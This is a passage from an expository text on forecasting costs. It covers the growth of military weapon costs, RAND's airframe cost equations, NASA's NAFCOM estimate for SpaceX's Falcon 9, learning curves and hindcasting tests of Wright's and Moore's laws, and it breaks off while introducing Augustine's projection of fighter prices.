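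Falling quantities are the easiest cause of higher unit costs to measure, but they are also partly a result of them. According to Marshall and Meckling, the military bought fewer units largely because each one cost more than planned. Adjusting for quantity is fair to the estimator, who priced a longer production run, but it understates the effect on the buyer, who paid more per unit and got fewer units.

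### Correcting the bias and living with the spread

Summers's adjusted factors for the 22 items average 2.4, so multiplying every early estimate by 2.4 would remove the bias, but fewer estimates would be close to the later cost. Five would be within 30% of it, compared with eight of the original estimates. One fighter would have cost a quarter of its corrected estimate, and one missile three times its corrected estimate. With a separate multiplier for each class of equipment, six estimates would be within 30%.

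Records of past programs can show the bias in cost estimates because the bias is the part of the error that programs share. The rest of the error depends on what happens to each program, such as which parts fail and what the military asks for along the way. As with the software models, more records give a better estimate of the average error but don't reduce how much individual programs vary around it.

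Harman and Henrichsen consider a fighter with an estimated cost of $1 billion, a technical advance of 12 and 42 months to delivery. Their formula for 1960s aircraft gives a most likely cost of $1.29 billion, with a range of $1.13 billion to $1.48 billion at one standard error either way. A six-month delay would raise the upper end to $1.5 billion. Two other formulas fitted to the same 13 estimates give $1.27 billion and $1.52 billion, so the choice of formula can shift the prediction by about one standard error.

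Errors in the cost estimates for individual weapons cancel out poorly when a few programs dominate a department's budget. The C-5A and F-111 made up more than half the cost of Harman and Henrichsen's sample from the 1960s. Decades later, RAND's *Air Force Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost Growth* traced the growth in the Air Force's costs mainly to three space programs and the F-35A fighter.

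The spread narrows as estimators learn more about the particular program, which is why later estimates are better. Until then, they can at least report the spread. Marshall and Meckling wanted every estimate to come with figures for its likely bias and error. *Perils of Portability* (2011), a conference presentation, similarly uses Selected Acquisition Reports to derive an average growth factor and a measure of the spread for a cost-risk tool. But Sipple and colleagues cite a 1998 survey of 300 risk analysts in which 44% of the cost ranges were intuitive judgments that used no historical data.

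Correcting the bias can also change it. A contractor who knows that the Pentagon adds 30% to every bid can safely bid lower, and the average error of past programs would then no longer apply. If estimators have already allowed for the usual growth, a further correction would count it twice and make the estimate too high. Harman and Henrichsen limit their method to estimates without such an allowance.

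## Airframes and rockets that lay outside the models' data

Many weapons in the defense record cost more than planned because contractors built something different from what the estimators had priced. But an estimate can also be wrong when the design stays the same, if the database contains no machines of that kind. Aircraft designers moved outside the data when they adopted composite materials and stealth. SpaceX, then a small private company, did so too when it developed its Falcon 9 rocket for a fraction of the cost that NASA's model gave.

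### Three attempts to improve the airframe equations

Between 1966 and 1976, RAND developed three airframe cost models based on weight and speed. Because these two features can't fully describe an aircraft, Hess and Romanoff fitted separate equations for each type of aircraft and tested variables for construction methods and program management. For fighters, they also tried an index of how advanced the technology was.

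Separate equations didn't work for bombers and transports because Hess and Romanoff had only eight in their sample. One, the B-58, flew at twice the speed of sound and cost so much more per pound than the others that Hess and Romanoff left it out. Of the other seven, the RB-66 was the lightest, the C-5 was about twice as heavy as the next largest, and four of the remaining five had nearly the same weight. The RB-66 and the C-5 therefore almost entirely determined the slope. The tooling equation implied that doubling an airframe's weight raises tooling hours by only 32%, and without those two aircraft there was no trend.

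The variables for construction and management did no better on these aircraft. In seven cases such a variable was statistically significant, but Hess and Romanoff found none of the resulting equations believable. One variable implied that an inexperienced contractor would need 75% to 80% more engineering hours than an experienced one. They had started with 20 candidate characteristics, and testing that many on seven aircraft will probably produce some relations by chance.

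Hess and Romanoff also left the technology index out of the equations they chose. Their equations for fighters use airframe weight alone, without even speed. For all types of aircraft together, they chose empty weight and speed, much the same pair that Large and colleagues had preferred in 1976.

An earlier RAND experiment had also cast doubt on specialized equations. Large (1977), in *A Comparison of Cost Models for Fighter Aircraft*, needed an estimate for the F-16 and asked whether equations fitted only to fighters would give a better one. Some did fit their data better. For engineering hours, a fighter equation using weight and specific power (thrust times speed, divided by weight) had an R² of 0.96, against 0.83 for an equation fitted to 31 aircraft of all types. Large then compared the estimates for four fighters with their actual costs. The table gives estimated total cost divided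 by actual cost, so 1.00 would be a perfect estimate.

| Equations | F-4 | F-111 | F-14 | F-15 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters only, weight and specific power | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 14% |
| Fighters only, weight and speed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 0.82 | 14% |
| 31 aircraft of all types | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 13% |
| RAND's 1976 equations | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 13% |
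| RAND's 1976 equations with date of first flight | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 12% |

The fighter equations were no more accurate than the others, although their data included all four aircraft. The F-15 is the table's only out-of-sample test, because the 1976 equations were fitted without it. Without using its date of first flight, they estimated its total to within 10%. That is a good result for a new fighter, but errors in the parts canceled out. The equations put tooling 18% too high, quality control 41% too low and development support (mockups and test parts) 35% too low.

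The version with a date shows the problem with projecting trends over time, because it extended the past fall in factory hours and rise in the real cost of materials. For the F-16, it estimated manufacturing labor at $99 million and materials at $89 million, compared with $140 million and $67 million without the date. The two trends nearly canceled in the total. Large doubted that the date was useful for current or future aircraft, and including it had made the F-15 estimates of both labor and materials worse.

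*Airframe RDT&E Cost Estimating*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, did find that equations for each type of aircraft were consistently and significantly more accurate for development costs than general ones. Large's results for engineering, a big part of development, also suggest a benefit. His fighter equations missed the four aircraft's engineering hours by 8% or 9% on average, and the general ones by 12% to 16%. Specialized equations seem better justified for design work than for the whole program, where manufacturing makes up a larger share as the production run grows.

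A mixed sample can have gaps that do not show up when each feature is checked separately. The Air Force's planned B-1A bomber had an airframe of about 150,000 pounds and a speed of Mach 2. Hess and Romanoff's sample of bombers and transports included a heavier aircraft, the C-5, and one equally fast, the B-58, but none that was both large and fast. An estimate for the B-1A would have assumed that the effect of speed on a small bomber also applies to one several times its weight.

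### Composites and stealth

Weight and speed were suitable measures for the aircraft of the 1950s, when air forces mainly wanted to fly faster and higher. According to Stem's *Estimating Future Air Dominance*, a 2018 paper from the Air Force Cost Analysis Agency, the top priorities became maneuverability and flexibility in the 1960s and 1970s, then stealth, and since 2000 affordable stealth and the combining of data from many sensors. As these priorities changed, speed stopped being a good indicator of how hard an aircraft was to build.

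One of the 1976 equations that Large reprints shows the effect. Manufacturing hours rise with speed to the power 0.42. The F-35 has a top speed of about Mach 1.6 and the F-15 about Mach 2.5, so for two airframes of the same weight the equation gives the F-35 about 17% fewer hours:

(1.6 / 2.5)^0.42 ≈ 0.83

The equation has no input for radar-absorbing surfaces or for sensors that share their data, so it can't account for their cost. Its estimate is lower for a slower aircraft, even if the designers gave up speed to get something more expensive.

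New materials were easier to patch in, and RAND researchers published a costing method for them in 1991. For a mixed airframe, an estimator can average multipliers like the ones Raj lists, weighting each by its material's share of the airframe. Suppose an airframe is 50% aluminum, 30% graphite-epoxy and 20% titanium, with factors of 1, 1.8 and 1.5:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.34

With a graphite-epoxy factor of 1.8, the airframe needs 34% more hours than an aluminum one of the same weight. If the factor is 1.1 instead, the airframe needs 13% more, and the estimate drops by 16%.

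The factors also go out of date. RAND's *New Processes for the Estimation of Military Airframe Costs*, a brief on a 2001 study, reports that composite parts cost significantly less to make than historical data had suggested. Those data came from earlier parts, which factories probably made while they were still learning how. Newer manufacturing methods also needed fewer hours per pound, for both metals and composites, and could cut manufacturing labor on a hypothetical future fighter by up to 17%. An estimator who applied factors from the first composite aircraft to later ones would have treated the extra cost of inexperience as a permanent cost of the material.

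Stealth aircraft were harder to estimate because at first there were no examples. Stem describes the B-2 bomber as the first aircraft whose stealth worked well with its aerodynamic shape. The F-22 and F-35 each went further, and all three suffered cost growth and delays. Stem warns that parametric methods may not predict the cost of a system that differs radically from those in their data. The cost growth doesn't prove that the equations failed, though, because the average major weapon had cost growth too.

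Analysts have since fitted equations to more than 80 military aircraft with stealth as one of the variables. That variable helps estimate the cost of the next stealth aircraft, but nobody could have fitted it in time for the B-2. The first version would also have been unreliable. Hess and Romanoff flagged any yes-or-no variable whose effect rested on a single aircraft, because the regression then can't separate the effect of the feature from the effects of everything else unusual about that aircraft.

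### NASA's cost model and the Falcon 9

Airframe estimators at least had ordinary aircraft to start from. For rockets, NASA used the NASA-Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM), a program that contains cost-estimating relationships for the parts of spacecraft and launchers. McAfee, Culver and Naderi (2011) explain in *NASA Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM)* that the user enters technical features of each subsystem, such as its weight, and rates how the organization will manage the project. NAFCOM then estimates development and production costs from the costs of past missions.

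The database grew from 65 missions in 1990 to 149 in 2011. All were NASA or Air Force projects, including some experimental X-vehicles, and none were commercial. Of the 14 missions new in 2011, the only launch hardware was a lighter fuel tank for the Space Shuttle, and most of the rest were satellites and space probes, so they added little data relevant to a rocket like Falcon 9.

NAFCOM's developers checked it by entering the final features of past missions and comparing the estimates with actual costs, and the error shrank in the latest versions. For launch vehicles, they used three stages of the Saturn moon rocket, the Shuttle orbiter, and the Shuttle's solid rocket motor and booster. But the check showed only how well NAFCOM could reproduce the costs of government programs already in its own database.

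In late 2010, NASA ran the NAFCOM cost model on Falcon 9 with two sets of management ratings. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives $3.977 billion for a traditional NASA project and $1.695 billion for a more commercial one, in 2010 dollars. The items behind the second figure add up to $1.659 billion, so the difference may come from two swapped digits. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, wrote in a letter to SpaceNews that the company had spent just over $300 million on Falcon 9 from the start of design to the first launch.

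NASA verified that figure, according to a NASA market assessment quoted in Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. NASA also verified about $90 million for Falcon 1, the company's smaller first rocket, which contributed somewhat to Falcon 9.

People often compare Falcon 9's $300 million development cost with the $4 billion estimate for NASA to develop it, but nobody can check that estimate because NASA never built the rocket. Only the estimate for commercial development can be compared with an actual cost, and it was about 5.5 times too high.

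### Accounting, inputs or a cheaper organization

Part of the gap comes from what the estimates covered. The commercial estimate included about $500 million for a contractor's fee, program support and contingency (a reserve for problems). A company developing its own rocket pays itself no fee, and it may never need the reserve. Without these items the estimate is about $1.16 billion, still nearly four times the reported cost.

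SpaceX could also have recorded some of the rocket's costs under other headings, but the company's total spending limits how much that could hide. Shotwell wrote that SpaceX had spent less than $800 million on everything since its founding in 2002, including Falcon 1 and its five flights, the Dragon cargo spacecraft, three launch sites, and two flights of Falcon 9. Even if all of that money had gone to Falcon 9, the commercial estimate would still be twice the actual cost.

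SpaceX's books don't include work that NASA staff did for the program, but Zapata estimates that NASA's management costs were about 5% of what it paid the company, compared with about 13% on traditional programs.

Errors in NASA's inputs account for much more. NASA staff found them when they visited SpaceX after the first estimates. The first run had counted the weight of some structures as electronics, treated a composite section as aluminum-lithium, and given too little credit for parts taken from Falcon 1 or bought off the shelf. It had also missed that nine controllers and their wiring were redundant copies, and had included one test rocket instead of two. Correcting these errors hardly changed the vehicle's total weight, which went from 45,600 pounds to 45,586. But a pound of electronics usually costs far more to develop than a pound of structure, and a copied part needs little new design.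 The table shows the estimates before and after the corrections, in millions of 2010 dollars.

| | First run, NASA approach | First run, commercial approach | Revised, cost-plus | Revised, fixed-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages with engines | 2,392 | 1,044 | 833 | 411 |
| Integration | 282 | 111 | 67 | 33 |
| Fee, support and contingency | 1,302 | 503 | 483 | 0 |
| Total | 3,977 | 1,659 | 1,383 | 443 |
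| Test rockets included | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The cost-plus column represents a traditional NASA project. The fixed-price column represents SpaceX's agreement, under which NASA paid the company set amounts as it reached milestones.

The estimate fell by a factor of 9 from the first column to the last. Correcting the technical inputs cut the traditional estimate by a factor of 2.9, even with a second test rocket added. Leaving out the fee, support and contingency cut it by a further factor of 1.5, and changing the management ratings cut it by another factor of 2.0. By this accounting, the wrong inputs mattered more than the difference between a NASA project and a commercial one. The size of each step depends somewhat on the order of the changes, but changing the management ratings had a similar effect on the first run, cutting the cost of the stages by a factor of 2.3.

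McAfee and colleagues report that the revised estimate of $443 million came within 13% of the cost under SpaceX's agreement. That is roughly its difference from $390 million, the combined cost of Falcon 9 and Falcon 1. But the revised inputs already accounted for parts that SpaceX had developed for Falcon 1, so the fairer comparison is probably the $300 million cost of Falcon 9 alone, which makes the estimate 48% too high. Since the $300 million covered costs only through the first launch, removing one of the two test rockets lowers the estimate to about $370 million and the error to about 24%.

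The improvement is also weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the estimators knew SpaceX's cost when they revised the inputs. An analyst who knows the answer will look harder for mistakes that make the estimate too high than for those that make it too low. Anyone could check the weights and materials, but the credit for older parts is partly a judgment, as are the management ratings, which cover government oversight, stable requirements, team efficiency, layers of management, early planning and secure funding. The database had no commercial projects, so the estimators had little evidence of how much cheaper a lean company should be.

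SpaceX attributed its low costs to its organization. It told NASA that development costs depend mainly on the number of people, and that it had few. It estimated that it could do work itself for 20 to 33 cents that would cost a dollar to subcontract, because of the subcontractor's overhead and profit. It also pointed to its smaller facilities. NASA thought SpaceX's workforce numbers supported its cost claims, but did not analyze the causes in detail.

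A rough calculation supports the argument about people. Joseph Hamaker, a cost analyst at SAIC, the company that developed NAFCOM's predictions, had guessed that Falcon 9 and Dragon together cost over $1 billion and probably $1.5 billion. Shotwell replied that Hamaker had assumed a constant workforce of over 1,000, a number SpaceX had only just reached. At an assumed $150,000 per person per year, 1,000 people would cost about $1.3 billion over eight and a half years. A workforce that grew steadily from zero to 1,000 would cost about $640 million, which is consistent with SpaceX's total spending of less than $800 million.

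A small workforce accounts for the low spending, but the size of the payroll doesn't show why so few people were enough. They may have been more productive, had less paperwork, or had an easier job because they could reuse designs and buy parts that earlier rocket builders had to invent.

### What one rocket can prove

Falcon 9 shows that a company could develop a rocket of its class for a few hundred million dollars. NASA had estimated that doing the work itself would cost between $1.7 billion and $4.0 billion, but that range was not what such a rocket had to cost. One success can't show the average cost of commercial development, because nobody makes this comparison for rockets that never fly. The same NASA program funded Rocketplane Kistler, which didn't get past the early stages. Zapata counts NASA's payments to Kistler as a cost of the process, which is reasonable, since in 2006 NASA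 couldn't know which company would succeed.

The program produced a second rocket, Orbital's Antares. Zapata puts its development cost at $596 million in 2017 dollars, compared with $360 million for Falcon 9. Both figures are far below the first NAFCOM estimates, which suggests that the savings came from the commercial approach in general rather than from something peculiar to SpaceX. But Antares is a smaller rocket and used Soviet-built engines and a first stage from Ukraine, so its designers also avoided much of the work that the projects in the database had to pay for.

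A forecaster in 2010 could have seen that the estimate was unreliable. The list of missions included no commercial projects, and changing the management ratings alone moved the estimate by a factor of 2.4. In the late 1980s, an analysis for SpaceHab, a commercial module that flew on the Shuttle, had also put the cost of leasing the module at $159 million, or 16% of the cost of buying one. SpaceHab's costs later exceeded the original estimates and nobody redid the comparison, so the analysis was weak evidence about the size of the saving. It did suggest that estimates based on NASA's usual costs would be too high for a commercial project.

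The forecaster could not have known from any of this to expect a fivefold error rather than a twofold one. Better information about the project would have helped more than a better formula. SpaceX's payroll, its spending on Falcon 1 and a correct parts list all existed before NASA's first estimate, and each pointed to a much lower cost.

In the same letter to SpaceNews, Shotwell argued that SpaceX had scaled up thrust tenfold from Falcon 1 to Falcon 9 and could do so again, building a rocket able to lift 150 metric tons to orbit within five years for a fixed price of no more than $2.5 billion. Cost had risen about 3.3 times from Falcon 1 to Falcon 9, from $90 million to $300 million. The same ratio would have put the larger rocket at about $1 billion, so her offer left ample room for costs to grow faster than before. But a power law fitted to two rockets matches both exactly, so the fit can't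 show whether the law holds for a third, and NASA never gave SpaceX the contract that would have tested it.

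## Learning curves projected beyond the data

Shotwell's offer of a larger rocket relied on a trend drawn from two rockets. Aircraft production is a fairer test of extrapolation because factories build one design hundreds of times and record the labor on each lot. The learning curve, in which labor per aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles, usually fits those records closely. It is probably the most regular trend in cost estimating, and the product, factory and unit of measurement change little as production continues.

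### The record from aircraft factories

In 1948 Armen Alchian, an economist working for RAND, was looking for ways to estimate the cost of competing weapon systems. He gained access to airframe production records and saw that it would have been an embarrassing mistake to relate cost to the rate of output and ignore the total number built. He finished a study of learning curves by 1949, but its data were military secrets, so it was not published until 1963, when it appeared in its original form as *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production* (Alchian, 1963).

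Alchian measured the errors in learning curve predictions, and Colasuonno (1967) gives his results in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. A curve averaged over the whole industry, or over one type of aircraft such as bombers, had a weighted average error of 25% on the first 1,000 aircraft. A curve fitted to the same manufacturer's past performance had an error of 22%. Using the manufacturer's own data therefore helped very little, much as software companies in the Finnish data gained little from using their own project records. Alchian saw no sign that hours per aircraft stopped falling, but he couldn't tell whether they would stop at much larger outputs.

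Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, asked whether the learning curve is a straight line in logarithms. One of his arguments, as Colasuonno reports it, doesn't depend on data. An airframe's total hours are the sum of the hours in several departments. If each department follows a straight line but the slopes differ, the total can't be straight, because the departments that learn fastest soon account for few of the hours and the total increasingly follows the slopes of the slower ones.

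A 1952 study by W. Z. Hirsch found average learning-curve slopes of 87.1% for machining and 75.4% for assembly, meaning that each doubling of output cut hours per unit to those percentages of their previous level. Suppose the first airframe takes 50,000 hours of each. Total hours fall by 19% between the first and second airframes, but by only about 15% per doubling near the thousandth, because machining improves more slowly and makes up a growing share of the total. A straight line on log-log axes through units 1 and 100 predicts 14,500 hours for unit 1,000, which is 7% below the 15,600 hours the two departments need.

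Asher found that a straight line extended from unit 100 to unit 1,000 could be off by more than 25%, which suggests that the curves of single departments flatten too. Over the shorter distance from unit 600 to unit 1,000, the error was negligible. The curve for total production cost bends more than the labor curve because the cost of materials falls slowly. Materials made up about 10% of the cost of the first aircraft and almost 40% of the cost of the thousandth.

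Asher also had an explanation for the straight lines in so much wartime data. The aircraft industry was switching from small batches to mass production and kept finding better methods until the war ended, so the flattening never had time to show. A decade later, Nicholas Baloff studied 28 cases of manufacturing that relied mainly on machines. In 20 of them, productivity rose for a while and then leveled off sharply. In the other eight, it was still rising when the records stopped. Baloff had no way to predict when the leveling would begin, which a forecaster would have needed to know.

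In *Guidelines and Metrics for Assessing Space System Cost Estimates* (2008), Bernard Fox, Kevin Brancato and Brien Alkire of RAND examined learning curves under nearly ideal conditions for an estimator: a nearly identical product, one factory, large lots, no break in production and an excellent fit to past data. Even then, curves fitted to early lots overestimated or underestimated the labor on later lots by about 25%.

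These figures of around 25% measure different things. Alchian's is an average over whole production runs, Asher's is the error at one distant unit, and the 2008 figure covers projections from one part of a run to another. Their similarity may be partly a coincidence. But all are far larger than an estimator would expect from the scatter around a typical fitted curve.

### Why the slope changes

Brent Johnstone, who estimates production costs at Lockheed Martin and has worked there on the F-16 and F-35 fighters, quotes the 2008 finding in *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (2022). He offers a reason for it, arguing that the learning curve is shaped like a stretched S when plotted on logarithmic axes.

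During development, hours per aircraft are high and fall slowly because engineers are still changing the design, parts arrive late, and workers install components at one station and remove them a few stations later. In early production, hours drop steeply as the design settles, the tools improve, and parts arrive steadily. Later the curve flattens because managers have already solved the easy problems. An estimator will therefore overestimate hours by extending the slope from development and underestimate them by extending the slope from early production.

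Despite its name, a learning curve reflects more than workers' learning. Johnstone cites an estimate that the practice workers get from repeating their tasks accounts for only slightly more than 20% of the improvement. The rest comes from such things as tooling, supervision, production methods and the flow of parts. There is no obvious reason why all of these should keep improving at one rate.

His example uses made-up data for 300 aircraft, with a change of slope at unit 101. The first leg starts at 5,192 hours and follows a 74.3% slope. The second follows an 89.9% slope, and its starting value of 1,497 hours is where that line would cross unit 1 if anyone extended it backward. For the last aircraft, the two legs give:

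first leg extended: 5,192 × 300^(−0.428) ≈ 450 hours

second leg: 1,497 × 300^(−0.154) ≈ 620 hours

At aircraft 300, the extended first leg is about 27% too low. Over all 200 aircraft after the break, it predicts roughly 110,000 hours, 17% less than the 133,000 given by the second leg. A single straight line through all 300 aircraft has an R² of 0.925, which many analysts would accept without looking further. Fitting two legs raises the R² to 0.97.

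Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Johnstone checks the improvement with a Chow test, a standard test for a structural break (a point at which the constants of a fitted relation change). It compares squared errors:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / K] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (N − 2K)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines before and after the break. K is the number of constants in each line, here two, and N is the number of aircraft. If there is no real break, F should be near 1. Johnstone reports that his data pass the test with 99.9% confidence. The two R² values imply an F of roughly 200, and about 7 would have been enough to pass.

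Johnstone chose unit 101 as the break by looking at the chart. Placing the break where the data seem to bend most makes the test too easy to pass, which matters when F is 8 but not when it is 200. A worse problem is that when only 100 aircraft have been built, the estimator has no data from after the break to test. Ten aircraft later, the two legs differ by only about 4%, which ordinary variation between aircraft could easily hide. By the time the test is conclusive, the company may have signed contracts for the next lots.

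Knowing about the S shape beforehand can help, if managers accept it. Johnstone describes an estimator who plans 300 aircraft with an 86% slope for ten development units, 72% up to about unit 100, and 82% after that. The program manager dislikes the odd shape and joins the first and last points with a straight line. That line has a slope of about 79%, close to the industry's standard 80%, so it would look reasonable to a customer. If the estimator was right, the first two production lots overrun by 21% and 15%.

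An estimator can also use the right slope but start counting from the wrong unit. In a case Johnstone takes from a real proposal, a special workshop had built 30 aircraft pylons on an 84% curve before the regular factory took over. The analyst gave the factory's first pylon the same hours as the workshop's last one, but counted it as unit 1 instead of unit 31. The estimated hours therefore fell 16% by the factory's second pylon and another 16% by its fourth, when the first 16% drop should have taken until unit 62. The estimate for 400 pylons came out at about half what the factory expected.

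### The same test on dozens of technologies

A single aircraft program provides one learning curve and one test of its projection. Economists and physicists have pooled the cost histories of many products, from transistors to beer, and tested forecasts by hindcasting. They fit a trend to the data up to some past year and compare its projection with what happened afterward.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas for projecting costs beyond the data, using 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. In Wright's law, the economists' name for the learning curve, cost depends on cumulative production. In a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production. The other formulas used annual production or combined two variables.

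In Nagy and colleagues' comparison of forecasting formulas, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. They dropped a formula that combined the date with cumulative production because it forecast very badly, even though it fitted the past well. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used data on 51 technologies to explain why it is so hard to tell whether costs follow cumulative production (Wright's law) or time (Moore's law). Cumulative production usually grows by a steady percentage each year, so its logarithm rises almost in a straight line over time. For solar modules, the natural logarithm of cumulative production rose by about 0.318 a year. The logarithm of cost fell by 0.380 for each unit of that rise, which corresponds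 to a 77% learning curve. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.121 a year, the same as a trend fitted to the dates alone.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production growth slows. If cumulative production of solar modules grew by only 0.10 a year for a decade, Wright's law would put their cost at 68% of its starting level, and Moore's law would put it at 30%. Past data can't settle which is right, since production in these records rarely slowed much. Lafond and colleagues also stress that nobody has established the causal direction, because lower prices can raise production and higher production can lower prices.

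The test gave Wright's law one advantage by using actual future production, which no forecaster has. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on the size of the error. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + shock

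The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks are random, with a standard deviation K. A shock has a lasting effect in this model because next year's cost starts from where this year's ended. With an ordinary trend line, cost is expected to return to the line after a bad year. For example, Nagy and colleagues made their solar forecast from a fitted line. Solar prices had risen in the years before their data ended in 2009, so the forecast began with a sudden drop back to the trend.

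The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and projects it from the latest cost. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error in logarithms is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the yearly shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misestimating the drift. An error in the yearly rate repeats every year, so this term grows with the square of the horizon, and it is larger when the historical record is short. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record.

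Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors were larger than they would be if each year's shock were independent, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years bad ones. Correcting for this correlation nearly doubles the variance at long horizons.

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. With 33 yearly changes behind them, the drift was −0.10 and K was 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. For the band around it:

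- 17 + 17²/33 is about 25.8.
- Multiplying by 0.15² gives a variance of 0.58, which the correction raises to about 1.07.
- The standard deviation is the square root, about 1.03, and two standard deviations are a factor of about 7.9 either way.

The 95% band for solar module prices in 2030 runs from about 2 cents to $1.18 per watt. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, even though the price had fallen by around 10% a year for decades.

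The table gives one standard deviation as a factor, using the same K and correction. About two thirds of outcomes should fall within that factor of the middle forecast, above or below.

| Years ahead | 33 yearly changes known | 5 yearly changes known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

Having only a short history makes little difference to a forecast of next year's cost but a very large one to a forecast twenty years out. The right-hand column is also too optimistic, because a forecaster with five yearly changes has to estimate K from them as well.

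The bands are also wider for technologies that improve faster. Across the technologies in the study, K, the size of the yearly shocks, was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of decline in cost. Milk got cheaper by about 2% a year, with a K of about 0.02. Transistors got cheaper by about 40% a year, with a K of 0.24.

Older data still improved the technology forecasts. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the history from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they should if the drift were constant. In software estimation, dropping old projects helped in some cases but not in others. The technology data contain breaks, some of them obvious, but Farmer and Lafond judged them too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts.

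### How often the bands held

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. They then compared the spread of the errors with the spread the formula predicts. Squared errors were about twice as large as the version without correlated shocks predicted. If the errors were normally distributed, a band meant to hold 95% of outcomes would have held only about 83%.

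With the correction, a statistical test could not distinguish the actual errors from the predicted ones, so a 95% band should have held close to 95% of outcomes. That is impressive for such a simple model, but it isn't a pure forecast, because the correction was fitted to the errors. It depends on one number, the strength of the link between successive shocks, which Farmer and Lafond set at 0.63 to match the errors. When they estimated it from the yearly cost changes instead, they got 0.25, and the resulting bands were too narrow. Fitting one number to thousands of forecasts leaves little room for overfitting, but a forecaster at the time would have had the narrower bands.

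Lafond and colleagues avoided that problem in their study of Wright's law by using the average link from the cost histories, 0.19, without tuning it to the forecast errors. They found the errors compatible with the model. But they knew future production, so their test left out some of the uncertainty a real forecaster faces.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, describes a smaller test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014. Every count from the next four years fell inside their prediction intervals, but four years is a short extrapolation from 44 years of data.

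In Farmer and Lafond's test, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, as they do when a learning curve flattens. Few of the technologies have records long enough to show this, so the evidence is limited.

### The technologies that were left out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, gasoline, corn and refined sugar. That was sensible for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement on the complete record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave out nuclear power. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) notes that reactors have become more expensive worldwide as experience accumulated, which is the reverse of a learning curve. Experts also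 missed this, and for several decades their forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

The 13 exclusions alone can't have distorted the result very much. If 95% bands held 95% of the time for the 53 technologies kept and a hypothetical 70% of the time for the 13 excluded, they would have held 90% of the time overall.

Products missing from the database are a bigger worry. Its compilers gathered whatever cost series they could find, largely from published studies of learning curves, and researchers are more likely to publish a curve for a product whose costs followed one. A product that failed after four years leaves too short a series to use. Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is probably strongly biased for this reason. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they reran their test on random halves of the 53 technologies, so a few products did not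 drive the outcome, but this check can't detect a bias that all 53 share.

The bands are therefore best read as assuming that the technology keeps improving. That assumption is fairly safe for a product with decades of falling costs and growing sales, but much less safe for a new one with five good years. For the new product, the formula already gives a wide band, and selection makes the true band even wider.

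The choice of technologies can also make forecasts look too pessimistic. The 2024 review describes a 2021 study that compared expert judgments and fitted trends with the later costs of six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict smaller cost reductions than occurred. An analyst who concluded that energy cost forecasts are generally too high, and so lowered the estimate for a reactor, would have made the error in nuclear forecasts worse.

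## Augustine's projection of fighter prices, checked forty years later

Costs fall as a factory builds more of one aircraft, but each new type of fighter has tended to cost more than the last. Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive and former Pentagon official, used that rise to make the best-known trend projection in defense. In a 1979 article he plotted the unit prices of American tactical aircraft (fighters and ground-attack planes) from 1910 onward and found that they quadrupled every ten years. He then extended the line until it met the one for the US defense budget. In 2054, he wrote, "the entire defense budget will purchase just one aircraft." He joked that the Air Force, Navy and Marines would have to share it.

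### From 5,000 fighters to one

Augustine published charts without the numbers behind them. Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine’s Law*, read growth rates off the charts of 15% a year for the price of a fighter, 2.5% for the defense budget and 5.5% for gross national product. All three rates are in nominal dollars, which include inflation. Growth of 15% a year is about fourfold growth in ten years, because 1.15^10 is about 4.

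Working back from Johnstone's figures, the lines stood at about $27 million for a fighter and $134 billion for the budget in 1980, so the whole budget would have bought about 5,000 fighters. With the price growing 15% a year and the budget 2.5%, that number halves every six years. It reaches one after 74 years, in 2054:

5,000 × (1.025 / 1.15)^74 ≈ 1

When the lines meet, a single fighter and the budget would each come to about $800 billion. By about 2114, one fighter would cost as much as the entire national product, some $3.6 quadrillion. The budget's slow growth makes the lines meet only slightly earlier. If the budget had grown as fast as national product, they would have met around 2079.

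### Three projections from one author

Johnstone compared the three lines with the 2019 values. The last column gives the yearly growth needed to go from the lines' 1980 starting points to those values.

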